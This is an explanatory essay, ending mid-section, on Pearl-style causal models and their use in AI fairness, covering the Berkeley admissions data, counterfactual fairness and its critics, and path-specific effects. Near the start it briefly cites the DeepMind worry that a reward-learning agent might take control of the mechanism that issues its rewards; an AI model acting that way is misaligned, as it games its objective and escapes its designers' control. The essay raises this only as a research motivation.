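# Causal models in AI fairness and AI safety research: shared tools and the question of exchange

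## What is a causal model, and why did machine learning adopt it around 2017?

A causal model is a mathematical description of which variables directly influence which others, and by what rule. It lets researchers work out what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Economists and epidemiologists had used causal models for decades before they mattered much in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs extract rules from data. From about 2017, one group of AI researchers used them to determine when a prediction discriminates, and another used them to determine what an artificial agent has an incentive to do.

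Fairness researchers worried about systems that score job applicants or borrowers and reproduce the discrimination in their training data. Deleting race or gender from the inputs does not remove the problem, since a postcode or a school can stand in for either. Safety researchers worried that agents, which are programs that choose actions to score highly on some objective, might do so in ways their designers never intended. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives an example of each worry. Designers may not want a classifier of job applications to use a candidate's ethnicity, or an agent that learns from rewards to take control of the mechanism that issues them. Both problems concern the route by which one thing influences another, which a correlation does not reveal.

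### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

Both groups use the version of causal modelling that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed. Its basic object is the structural causal model, a set of variables in which a function of the direct causes and a random background term determines each variable:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, and $U_i$ for everything else that affects it. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so the right-hand side produces the left and the equation cannot be rearranged. Modellers usually assume that the $U_i$ are independent of one another because, as Schölkopf (2019) explains in *Causality for Machine Learning*, a dependence between two of them would mean that the model is missing a variable that influences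 both. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

A small invented example shows the machinery at work. An employer scores applicants. Let $A$ be a sensitive attribute (a characteristic such as race or gender that should not improperly affect a decision), with half the applicants at $A = 0$ and half at $A = 1$. Let $T$ be years of training and $S$ the employer's score, and suppose that

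$$T := 4 + 2A + U_T, \qquad S := 10 + 5T + 3A + U_S,$$

where $U_T$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability and $U_S$ averages zero. The graph has three arrows: $A \to T$, $T \to S$ and $A \to S$.

An intervention, written $do(T = 7)$, sets $T$ to 7 from outside. The modeller replaces the equation for $T$ with $T := 7$ and leaves the other equations unchanged, which removes the arrow into $T$ from the graph. Observing $T = 7$ instead picks out the applicants who already have seven years of training. They all have $A = 1$, because nobody with $A = 0$ has more than five years, so their average score is $10 + 35 + 3 = 48$. If the employer gave everybody seven years of training, half of them would still have $A = 0$, and the average would be 46.5. Someone who compared applicants with seven years and with three would conclude that the four extra years add 23 points, when they add 20. *Causal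 Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge shows the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and jamming it at zero doesn't change the pressure.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for a particular individual if another variable had been different. For example, we might ask what an applicant with $A = 0$, five years of training and a score of 37 would have scored if $A$ had been 1. Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

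1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to recover her background terms. From $5 = 4 + U_T$ comes $U_T = 1$, and from $37 = 10 + 25 + U_S$ comes $U_S = 2$.
2. *Action.* Set $A := 1$, whatever normally determines $A$.
3. *Prediction.* Run the equations again with her own background terms. Training becomes $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$, and the score becomes $10 + 35 + 3 + 2 = 50$.

She would have scored 13 points more, 3 through the direct arrow and 10 through training. Path-specific definitions of fairness start from splits like this one. By contrast, applying the intervention $do(A = 1)$ to the whole population gives an average score of only 43. Kaddour and colleagues explain that an intervention leaves the background terms at their original distribution, while a counterfactual first updates them on what happened. In this example the update determines their exact values, but more often it leaves a range, and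 the answer is a probability. Nobody can observe the same woman in both groups, so the figure of 50 is only as accurate as the equations.

### Reading a graph without the equations

Often a researcher is willing to commit to the arrows without knowing the functions. The arrows alone determine which variables can carry information about which others, given the variables already observed. The rule for working this out is d-separation, which finds every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks each path three nodes at a time.

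- In a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, information passes along the path unless one knows $Z$.
- In a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, the common cause $Z$ makes $X$ and $Y$ informative about each other, again unless one knows $Z$.
- In a collider, $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, nothing passes unless one knows $Z$ or something further downstream of it.

A path is closed if any of its segments is closed, and two variables are d-separated when every path between them is closed. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the collider, which people find surprising, with an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Learning of an earthquake ordinarily doesn't change the probability of a burglary, but after the company has called, it lowers that probability because the earthquake accounts for the alarm.

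If two variables are d-separated, they are independent whatever the model's functions are, but if they are not d-separated, it follows only that some choice of functions makes them dependent. A graph can therefore rule out an influence, but it can't establish more than that an influence is possible. The same limit applies to the results on agents' incentives.

### The Berkeley admissions case

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the figures in the journal *Science* in 1975, and statistics teachers have used them ever since. (Many textbooks add that Berkeley faced a lawsuit over them, a story that the Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) treats as a legend.) Individual departments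 made the decisions, and Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the numbers for the six largest:

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
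| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Across the six departments, the admission rate was 15 points higher for men than for women, yet women did better in four of them. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Teachers present this as Simpson's paradox, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define as an association that holds in a whole population and reverses in every subpopulation. Berkeley comes close to this definition but doesn't strictly meet it, because men did slightly better in C and E. When Freedman and colleagues weight the departments by their total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes, the admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell likewise found a small bias in favour of women after pooling the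 data department by department. They traced the problem to upbringing and schooling that had steered women towards crowded fields.

Pearl puts a graph under this. Gender influences the choice of department, the department influences admission, and gender may also influence admission directly. Department choice is therefore a mediator, a variable on a causal path from gender to the outcome. To isolate the direct arrow he imagines an experiment in which the women keep their department preferences but state on the form that they are male. If nothing else confuses the picture, the average change in their admission rate is

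$$\sum_d \big[P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{male}, d) - P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{female}, d)\big]\, P(d \mid \text{female}).$$

With the rounded rates in the table, this comes to almost exactly zero. The women's rate is 30.3%, and it would also have been 30.3% at men's rates in the departments the women chose. On this calculation, the whole gap comes from the choice of department. If instead the men keep their choices and write "female", their rate rises from 44.5% to 51.5%, mostly because of department A. The size of the direct effect therefore depends on whose choices we hold fixed, and the four-point advantage for women in the pooled figures is an average of the two results.

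A direct effect of zero does not clear the university, for at least two reasons. First, the route through departments may itself involve mistreatment. If women stayed away from a department because it was known for treating them badly, the department is partly responsible for the gap, even if its committee never marked a woman down. Second, the table omits qualifications. If better-qualified people both aim for different departments and get in more often, department choice is a collider because gender and qualification both influence it, and the two become correlated among applicants to the same department. If the few women who applied to department B were stronger than its men, equal admission rates there would point to discrimination against them.

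More data of the same kind would not help. Pearl's three-variable graph joins every pair of variables, and Pearl (2018) observes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that such a graph has no testable implications, so the data can neither refute nor support it. Under the causal reading, people have to state the assumption their verdict depends on. Researchers who later combined fairness with the study of incentives returned to the same case.

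Some critics object to the imagined experiment itself. Pearl connects it with a test that an American appeals court stated in 1996, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) sets out the philosopher Lily Hu's argument that this makes no sense for race, because one cannot switch a person's race while keeping their other attributes the same. She criticizes a well-known field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the names on fictitious résumés. Pearl usually looks for something narrower that could change. In *Lord's Paradox*, a paper about diets and weight, he suggests that readers who are uneasy about gender as a cause think of hormones instead,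 and in the Berkeley experiment he uses the entry on the form. This seems a fair answer when the question is how a committee reacts to a form, but it is weaker when the question is how being a woman in 1973 affected an applicant's whole education.

### How the framework reached machine learning

None of this was new in 2017. Pearl traces structural models to econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1980s, when AI ran on hand-written rules, his work brought probability into the field through graphs whose nodes have conditional probabilities. Machine-learning researchers adopted those graphs but, according to Schölkopf, mostly ignored their causal meaning. Pearl later replaced the conditional probabilities with functions and background terms, which make counterfactuals computable. His book *Causality* appeared in 2000.

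The career of Schölkopf, who directs a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, illustrates the delay. He heard Pearl speak in 2001 and was fascinated, but continued with other work because his own methods were doing well. A friend, Dominik Janzing, drew him back to the subject in 2004. Their group held a workshop in 2009 that brought them into the causality community, and their student Jonas Peters went to Microsoft to work on causal analysis of online advertising. By 2017 the three had published a textbook.

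The main change by then was that machine learning had succeeded, but its guarantees hold only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and in use they often do not. Schölkopf gives the examples of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow because it is on a beach, and a web shop that suggests a laptop to somebody looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are correlated, but buying the laptop leads people to buy the rucksack, not the reverse. A recommendation is an intervention, so the shop needs to know which purchase causes the other, and the correlation does not show this. Schölkopf's programme assumes that the mechanisms in a causal model are separate, so that when one changes, the others usually stay the same. A system that has learned the mechanisms should therefore cope better with change. He also wants machines to learn the variables themselves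 from raw data such as images, and hopes that such variables would be more robust, easier to interpret and fairer.

Discrimination was also among the complaints. In 2017, NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference, published two papers on causal definitions of fairness: "Counterfactual fairness", by Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, and "Avoiding discrimination through causal reasoning", whose authors include Schölkopf and Janzing. The conference also hosted workshops on causality that year and in 2018.

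Pearl himself attacked the field in January 2018. He sorts questions into three levels. Association asks what seeing one thing implies about another, intervention asks what happens if we act, and counterfactuals ask what would have happened had we acted otherwise. Information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. Sales records do not show what doubling the price would do, and even a controlled drug trial cannot show what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the drug. He places deep learning at the lowest level, along with curve fitting, and argues that a cleverer objective does not raise it as long as it still optimises a property of the observed data. His examples of questions that need more than association include whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination and whether someone about to quit a job should do so.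 The first is central to the fairness work, and the second is a decision problem of the sort that safety researchers would soon draw as a graph.

The ordering of the levels is mathematical and does not go out of date. Pearl's claim that machine learning operates almost exclusively at the lowest level was always less secure. Schölkopf points out that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by acting and receiving rewards, sometimes estimates the effects of interventions directly because it carries them out itself. Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal methods depend on assumptions that often cannot be tested with the data at hand, and sometimes cannot be tested with any data.

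By the end of the decade, anyone in machine learning who wanted to talk about influence rather than correlation had a ready-made language for it. The language had a textbook and a prominent advocate, who was giving talks at laboratories including DeepMind. Everitt and colleagues credit their definitions of causal graph, causal model and d-separation to Pearl, and their decision and utility nodes to Howard and Matheson (1984). Kusner and Silva helped write both "Counterfactual fairness" and the survey by Kaddour and colleagues, which also takes its structural causal models from Pearl.

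Schölkopf retells an old puzzle about why storks and human births are correlated across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both, and data on storks and births alone are not enough to tell which is true. Similarities between fairness and safety research could likewise come from influence in either direction or from a common source. A common source is the simplest explanation, because both groups read Pearl. A $do$-operator or a d-separation test in a safety paper is therefore almost no evidence of influence from fairness research. Better evidence would be an idea not found in Pearl that one group developed and the other then used and cited.

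## What did counterfactual fairness add, and what is said against it?

Before 2017, fairness researchers mostly tested a prediction rule by comparing groups in a table of predictions and outcomes. *Demographic parity* requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Equalized odds* requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. Among borrowers who will repay, for example, every racial group must get loans at the same rate, and the same must hold among borrowers who will default. *Calibration* requires people with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group, so that borrowers who score 70 repay equally often whatever their race. These tests need no theory of how the data came about, but without one they can give the same result for two cases that most people would judge differently.

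### Two lenders with the same data

Hardt, Price and Srebro constructed such a pair of cases in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Suppose loan applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, $A = 1$ or $A = -1$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for those who repay and $-1$ for those who default.

In one case, group membership, $A$, influences repayment, $Y$, and the applicant's financial record, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus random noise. The most accurate score is then $X_2 + A$, so the lender adds a bonus or a penalty for the applicant's group. In the other case, group membership influences wealth, $X_3$, and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is then $X_3$, and the lender does not need to know the applicant's group.

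Hardt, Price and Srebro chose the numbers so that group, outcome and best score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both lenders must therefore pass or both fail any test that uses only these three quantities, although only one of them profiles by group. Adding the remaining features to the data hardly helps, because wealth equals the record plus the group term in both cases, and the data do not show which of them produces the others. The paper recommends equalized odds only as a way to find concerns that need further scrutiny.

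In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) drew the two cases as causal graphs, which show the difference clearly. They concluded that researchers should argue less about which statistical criterion is right and more about what they are willing to assume about how the data were generated.

### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that depends on that process. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and sensitive attribute $a$, and for every other value $a'$ the attribute could take,

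$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} \mid x, a).$$

The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the value of the attribute, so the left side is the prediction for the person as she is. The right side is the prediction she would have received had her attribute been $a'$, with her background terms $U$ carried over by abduction. Both sides condition on the same real person, so the definition never compares two different people.

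The applicant in the earlier example has $A = 0$ and five years of training, and would have had seven years with $A = 1$. If the employer predicts her score from training alone, the best prediction is 36.5 for her as she is and 48 for her counterfactual self. This predictor is unfair by this definition even though it doesn't use $A$. If the employer instead works out her background term, $U_T = T - 4 - 2A = 1$, and predicts $36.5 + 5U_T$, the result is 41.5 whichever group she belongs to.

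Two features of this predictor tend to surprise people. First, the employer has to know $A$ in order to cancel its influence. Second, applicants with equal records get different predictions if they differ in $A$, and under this definition they should. An applicant with $A = 1$ and the same five years of training gets a prediction of only 31.5, because five years is a poor result for someone with his advantages.

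Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, while members of one race like red cars for unrelated reasons. Let $A$ be race, $U$ aggression, $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ the preference for red and $Y = \gamma U$ the accident rate. An insurer who uses colour alone overcharges members of that race. An insurer who fits an ordinary regression on colour and race obtains $\frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A$, which simplifies to $\gamma U$, so the prediction depends only on aggression. This works because race has no effect on accidents in the example. If race did affect accidents, the same regression would include that effect in its predictions and would no longer be fair.

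By a simple lemma, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute $A$, meaning that no chain of arrows leads to them from $A$. Abduction gives the same background terms on both sides of the definition's equation, because it uses the same evidence for both. The action step then changes $A$, and in the prediction step this change can spread only along chains of arrows that start at $A$. Every non-descendant therefore keeps its value, and so does anything computed from non-descendants alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The employer's predictor uses $T$, which is a descendant of $A$, but in a combination that removes the influence of $A$. Safety researchers later proved a theorem that connects this criterion with agents' incentives.

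Only part of counterfactual fairness was already in Pearl's work. In their textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell ask how probable it is that an existing decision would have gone the other way if the person had belonged to another group, and they use the decision itself as evidence about her. That suits a court reviewing an employer's past decision. Kusner and colleagues want to design a new predictor, so they leave the decision out of the evidence and turn the question into a constraint on what the predictor may use.

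They also considered a weaker requirement, that $do(A = a)$ and $do(A = a')$ give the same distribution of predictions across the population. A predictor could meet it by treating half the people much worse because of their group and the other half much better. Ruling this out requires a claim about individuals, which is the hardest kind to support with data.

### Three levels of assumption, and the law school data

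How much a modeller must assume depends on what the predictor uses. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

1. The predictor uses only observed variables that are not descendants of $A$. The modeller needs to know roughly what comes before what, but in practice race and gender influence almost everything that anyone records about a person, and few variables remain.
2. The modeller postulates a hidden variable, such as knowledge, which influences the observed ones with some randomness, and estimates it for each person.
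3. The modeller writes each observed variable as a function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs. This extracts the most information and requires the strongest assumptions.

They tested the three levels on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, which contains entrance exam (LSAT) scores, earlier college grades and first-year law school grades. The task was to predict the first-year grades without bias by race or sex. Since they believed that race and sex influence all three measures, there was no measure that a Level 1 predictor could use. At Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, independent of race and sex, influences the exam score and both sets of grades. At Level 3, they predicted the exam score and college grades from race and sex, and kept the part of each that race and sex did not explain.

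The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a predictor that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left those two out. It was 0.929 for the Level 2 predictor and 0.918 for Level 3, so the fair predictors' errors were about 5 or 6% higher than the unrestricted predictor's. To check the first two predictors for counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true, used it to generate students with race or sex changed, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that omitted race and sex, and changing sex had little effect. This demonstrates the method but is not evidence about law schools. The same predictors could get a different result under a different model of how race influences grades.

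The paper acknowledges that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from perfect experiments, and that these equations can imply different counterfactuals. It recommends testing what one can, treating the rest as conjecture, and, where several models remain plausible, satisfying the criterion approximately in all of them.

### Is a fair prediction any use in an unfair world?

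The lost accuracy looks less troubling because the errors are measured against first-year grades, which the researchers themselves considered biased. Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for a population free of the bias.

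But lenders have to deal with the actual population. Suppose customers avoid a shop because of its owner's ethnicity, and the lost business makes her more likely to default. A counterfactually fair predictor ignores this part of the risk, so the bank may give her a loan that ruins her. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, a defence of the criterion by one of its four inventors, accepts that this objection is more fundamental than the technical ones. He replies that a higher risk of failure is not a certainty, that lenders can still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and that society could bear more of the cost of failure, for instance by backing such loans with public funds. This is a reasonable answer, but much of it concerns who should pay for discrimination, and no property of a predictor can settle that question.

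A year after the original paper, the same four researchers moved from predictions to policies. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) describe fair prediction as often "too little, too late", because people have lost their opportunities before anyone collects the data. They ask instead how to distribute a limited resource so that it does the most good without adding to a privileged group's advantage.

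Their example is a housing subsidy that only one of two people can have. In a society that discriminates against the minority, it would raise a minority member's income over ten years by $100,000 and a majority member's by $150,000. Maximising total income gives the subsidy to the majority member. Kusner and colleagues add a constraint that nobody may gain more than a set amount, $\tau$, over what they would have had under the same policy as a member of the other group. If $\tau$ is below $50,000, the subsidy must go to the minority member, and total income is $50,000 lower. They formulate the constraint so that it needs an equation only for the outcome, which experiments could in principle estimate, and apply the method to funding for advanced classes in New York City schools. The problem now has actions, an objective and a limit on the causal route by which the objective may improve, so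 it looks much more like the decision problems that safety researchers study.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues call making claims about individuals a delicate task, and they wanted to avoid it. They instead ask the modeller to label variables in the graph, and offer two definitions that start from opposite presumptions.

The sceptical presumption treats every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if any directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through such a variable. Someone who accepts department choice as resolving in the Berkeley case will object only to the direct arrow from gender to admission. If wealth is the resolving variable for the two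 lenders, the lender who adds a bonus for group membership exhibits unresolved discrimination and the lender who uses wealth does not. Because their data are identical, Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that no statistical criterion can detect unresolved discrimination in general. The theorem requires some dependences in the graph to cancel exactly in the data. If we assume that such coincidences don't occur, the data can sometimes show whether there is unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences arise naturally here, because people design fair predictors precisely to make influences cancel.

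Under the benevolent presumption, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, which is a variable such as a name or the language spoken at home that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction. A predictor $R$ exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if interventions on the proxy $P$ leave its distribution unchanged:

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'.$$

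Suppose earlier employers favoured certain names, so that an applicant's name $P$ influenced her experience $X$, and her group $A$ also influenced her experience in other ways: $X = \alpha A + \beta P + N_X$, where $N_X$ is noise. Withholding the name from the predictor does not help, because its effect remains in $X$. The predictor $R = \lambda(X - \beta P)$ removes that effect. The group's other influence, $\alpha A$, stays in the prediction, which the benevolent presumption allows. But $\beta$ is hard to obtain. Regressing experience on names would mix some of the group's influence into the estimate, because the group affects both.

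Removing unresolved discrimination is harder still. If a resolving variable and the group both influence $X$, the modeller can cancel the group's own contribution only if the predictor has access to $A$. Otherwise the safe course is to discard $X$, which also discards the acceptable information that came through the resolving variable.

Most of the moral judgement lies in the choice of labels, which the mathematics does not supply. In principle, a proxy is any descendant of the attribute that the modeller chooses to call one. Legal scholars have looked for a firmer definition. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets this definition beside that of Prince and Schwarcz, for whom a feature is a proxy when it predicts the outcome because of its association with the protected characteristic. On their account, why a feature predicts well is a fact that one could investigate. *What is Proxy Discrimination?*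 (2022) compares statistical, causal and intention-based notions and finds no single clear definition, only a cluster of related concerns.

### Can race be switched?

All this assumes that "had she been of another race" describes something definite. Lily Hu, whose objection came up with the Berkeley case, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this assumption in causal fairness models in 2020. They argue that race and gender consist of many social facts and are not single traits that produce those facts. If being steered away from engineering was part of being a woman in 1973, then it was not an effect of being a woman, and no causal arrow should run from one to the other. We could not change an applicant's gender and then compute her new choice of department, because changing her gender would already have changed part of that choice. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion. *Counterfactual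 Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) summarizes their view as being that counterfactual fairness may rest on an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2017. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if carrying out all of them together is not. Changing the name on a job application, for example, intervenes on how an employer perceives race. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race is a cause, since the claim that unfairness is real depends on causal chains that begin with race. Silva, less patiently, calls the objection an old zombie. He repeats a jibe that many statisticians who make it have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race influences test scores, though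 their employer has no bearing on whether they are right. Kilbertus and colleagues concede more to the objection, which is one reason they intervene on proxies rather than on race itself.

Treating race as a bundle makes counterfactuals about it meaningful, but somebody has to decide what the bundle contains. If it contains only what an employer sees on a form, schooling is not a descendant of race, and a predictor may use it freely. If it contains the family and neighbourhood a child grows up in, schooling is a descendant, and so are the exam score and the grades. The law school model uses the broader bundle without listing what it includes. Since the lemma depends on which variables are descendants, the choice of bundle can determine whether a predictor passes.

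### Is it only demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter object that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, the simplest of the statistical criteria and one of the most criticised. They offer a proof in each direction.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background terms are independent of the sensitive attribute. A counterfactually fair predictor treats each person as it would have treated her in the other group, so averaging over everyone under this assumption gives the two groups the same distribution of predictions. The original paper included a version of this result in an appendix.

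The other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, is the contentious one. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the hidden background variable, and define a new predictor that outputs this variable. Changing $A$ does not change the variable, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that they chose the causal model to suit the predictor, and they cite a result by Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) that the implication fails when the model is fixed in advance.

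Silva's counterexample shows that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. In a simple version, two groups have the same bell-shaped distribution of test scores, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor reports the score, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on what each person would have scored in the other group. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's two potential scores. If $\rho = 1$, each person would have scored the same in either group, and the predictor is fair. If $\rho = 0$, people who scored 2 would on average have scored 0 in the other group, so the predictor treats them quite differently because of their group. No experiment can measure $\rho$, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

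Silva is right that a variable a modeller defines as the output of a predictor gives no information about what would have happened to anyone. His example also shows how much the tidier models assume. The employer in the invented example could recover a fair prediction only because the equations give each applicant one background term that would be the same in either group, which amounts to setting $\rho = 1$. If the fair predictor often coincides with a simple rescaling within groups in published examples, assumptions like this are a large part of the reason.

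Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law school experiment and added two benchmarks that use no causal model. One rescales the predictions within each group to the same average and spread. The other finds each person's percentile within her own group and moves her to that percentile of the whole population.

| Predictor | Error in Kusner and colleagues | Error in Rosenblatt and Witter | Group differences in the re-run |
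|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.873 | 0.881 | very clear |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 | 0.933 | very clear |
| Level 2 (knowledge) | 0.929 | 0.936 | none detected |
| Level 3 (error terms) | 0.918 | 0.908 | very clear |
| Rescaling within groups | – | 0.919 | none detected |
| Percentiles within groups | – | 0.921 | none detected |

The benchmarks match the groups as well as Level 2 does and have smaller errors. Level 3 is more accurate than either, but its predictions differ between groups, which they should not do if the error terms are independent of race and sex. Silva answers that an algorithm's failure means little when the causal model behind it is wrong. That answer defends the definition but leaves the Level 3 model of these data in doubt, because independence was one of the few assumptions that could be tested against the data. The accuracy figures deserve less weight,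 because the two papers' results for the predictor that leaves out race and sex differ by 0.039, more than the gap between most of the methods.

The half of the equivalence that holds also has limits, because the sensitive attribute is often statistically dependent on factors it does not cause. Suppose a college attracts older applicants mainly from one group. Age is not an effect of group membership, so a counterfactually fair predictor may use it, and the groups will then receive different predictions. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) stress this kind of selection, and imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study but whose grades equal those of other applicants. She must be exceptional, yet they fear that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as average. Silva replies that if the model assumes the disability never raises a grade, then a predictor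 that rewards both her actual grade and the grade she would have had without the disability ranks her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same record. This works, but the modeller has to supply the assumption, because a model fitted only to those who managed to apply could easily fail to capture it.

Anthis and Veitch argue that there are several equivalences rather than one. Counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity when the problem with the data is measurement error, with equalized odds when the outcome influences which cases enter the data, and with calibration when the predictors influence which cases enter. An auditor can then sometimes test a counterfactual claim with an ordinary table, but must first decide on causal grounds which table to use.

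*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if nothing else confounds gender, department and admission, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Berkeley's six largest departments together admitted men at a higher rate, so under that assumption their decisions were not counterfactually fair, however small the direct effect of gender. This is because the basic definition also treats gender's effect through department choice as unfair. Kusner and colleagues saw this difficulty, and their appendix lets the modeller exempt that effect if the choice was the applicant's own. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell had already raised the question of whether it was, by pointing to upbringing and schooling.

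## How do path-specific definitions separate fair from unfair influence?

Counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as unfair. Many people would object to only some of these paths. Kusner and colleagues, for example, allow in their appendix that influence through department choice in Berkeley admissions may be fair. To make this distinction in general, a modeller has to measure only the influence that travels along chosen paths.

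An ordinary intervention that fixes everyone's department blocks the route from gender to admission through departments, leaving only the direct arrow. Ordinary interventions can't isolate the route through departments, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to fix. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) solves this problem by switching off arrows instead of fixing variables.

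Let $g$ be the set of arrows on the chosen paths, and suppose that $A$ changes from a reference value $a^*$ to $a$. Pearl replaces each equation $f_i$ with

$$f_i^*(\mathrm{pa}_i, u; g) = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(g),\ \mathrm{pa}_i^*(\bar g),\ u\big).$$

Inputs along arrows in $g$ respond to the change, while inputs along the other arrows, $\bar g$, keep the values they would have had for the same individual under $a^*$. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the change in this modified model.

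We return to the employer's equations, $T := 4 + 2A + U_T$ and $S := 10 + 5T + 3A + U_S$, and the applicant with $A = 0$, $U_T = 1$ and $U_S = 2$, who scored 37 after five years of training. To find the effect along $A \to T \to S$, we keep $A$ at 0 in the equation for the score, which becomes $S := 10 + 5T + U_S$. Changing $A$ to 1 in the equation for training raises her training to seven years and her score to 47, so the effect is 10, the product of the coefficients 2 and 5. To find the effect along the direct arrow $A \to S$, we keep her training at five years and change $A$ to 1 in the equation for the score. Her score rises to 40, an effect of 3. The two effects add up to the total effect of 13.

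The direct and mediated effects add up to the total because the model is linear. Suppose training raised the score more for people with $A = 1$, so that the score had an extra term $AT$. The direct effect for this applicant would then be 8 and the mediated effect 10, but the total would be 20, because 2 points appear only when both routes change together. This kind of interaction is also why the direct effect at Berkeley depended on whose department choices stayed fixed.

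In a hiring case, the direct effect is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as women's. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications and employers still knew that they were men. Pearl suggests that a policy maker who plans to forbid questions about gender could use the indirect effect to predict the remaining disparity. Safety researchers later used the same construction to write objectives for agents. Part of the construction came from epidemiology. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl's "natural" direct effect is the "pure" direct effect that Robins and Greenland defined in 1992.

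### When no experiment can measure a path

A path-specific effect can have a clear definition and still be impossible to calculate from data. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the pattern responsible, which needs only four variables. Suppose group membership $A$ influences schooling $E$, schooling influences a test score $T$, and an admissions committee looks at both:

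$$A \to E, \qquad E \to T, \qquad T \to D, \qquad E \to D.$$

The committee accepts the direct influence of schooling on its decision $D$ but considers the influence through the test unfair, perhaps because coaching raises scores. To isolate the unfair path, we have to imagine an applicant whose test score reflects the schooling she would have had in the other group, while the committee still sees her actual schooling. Avin and colleagues call schooling a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes her story, because it has to take two values at once.

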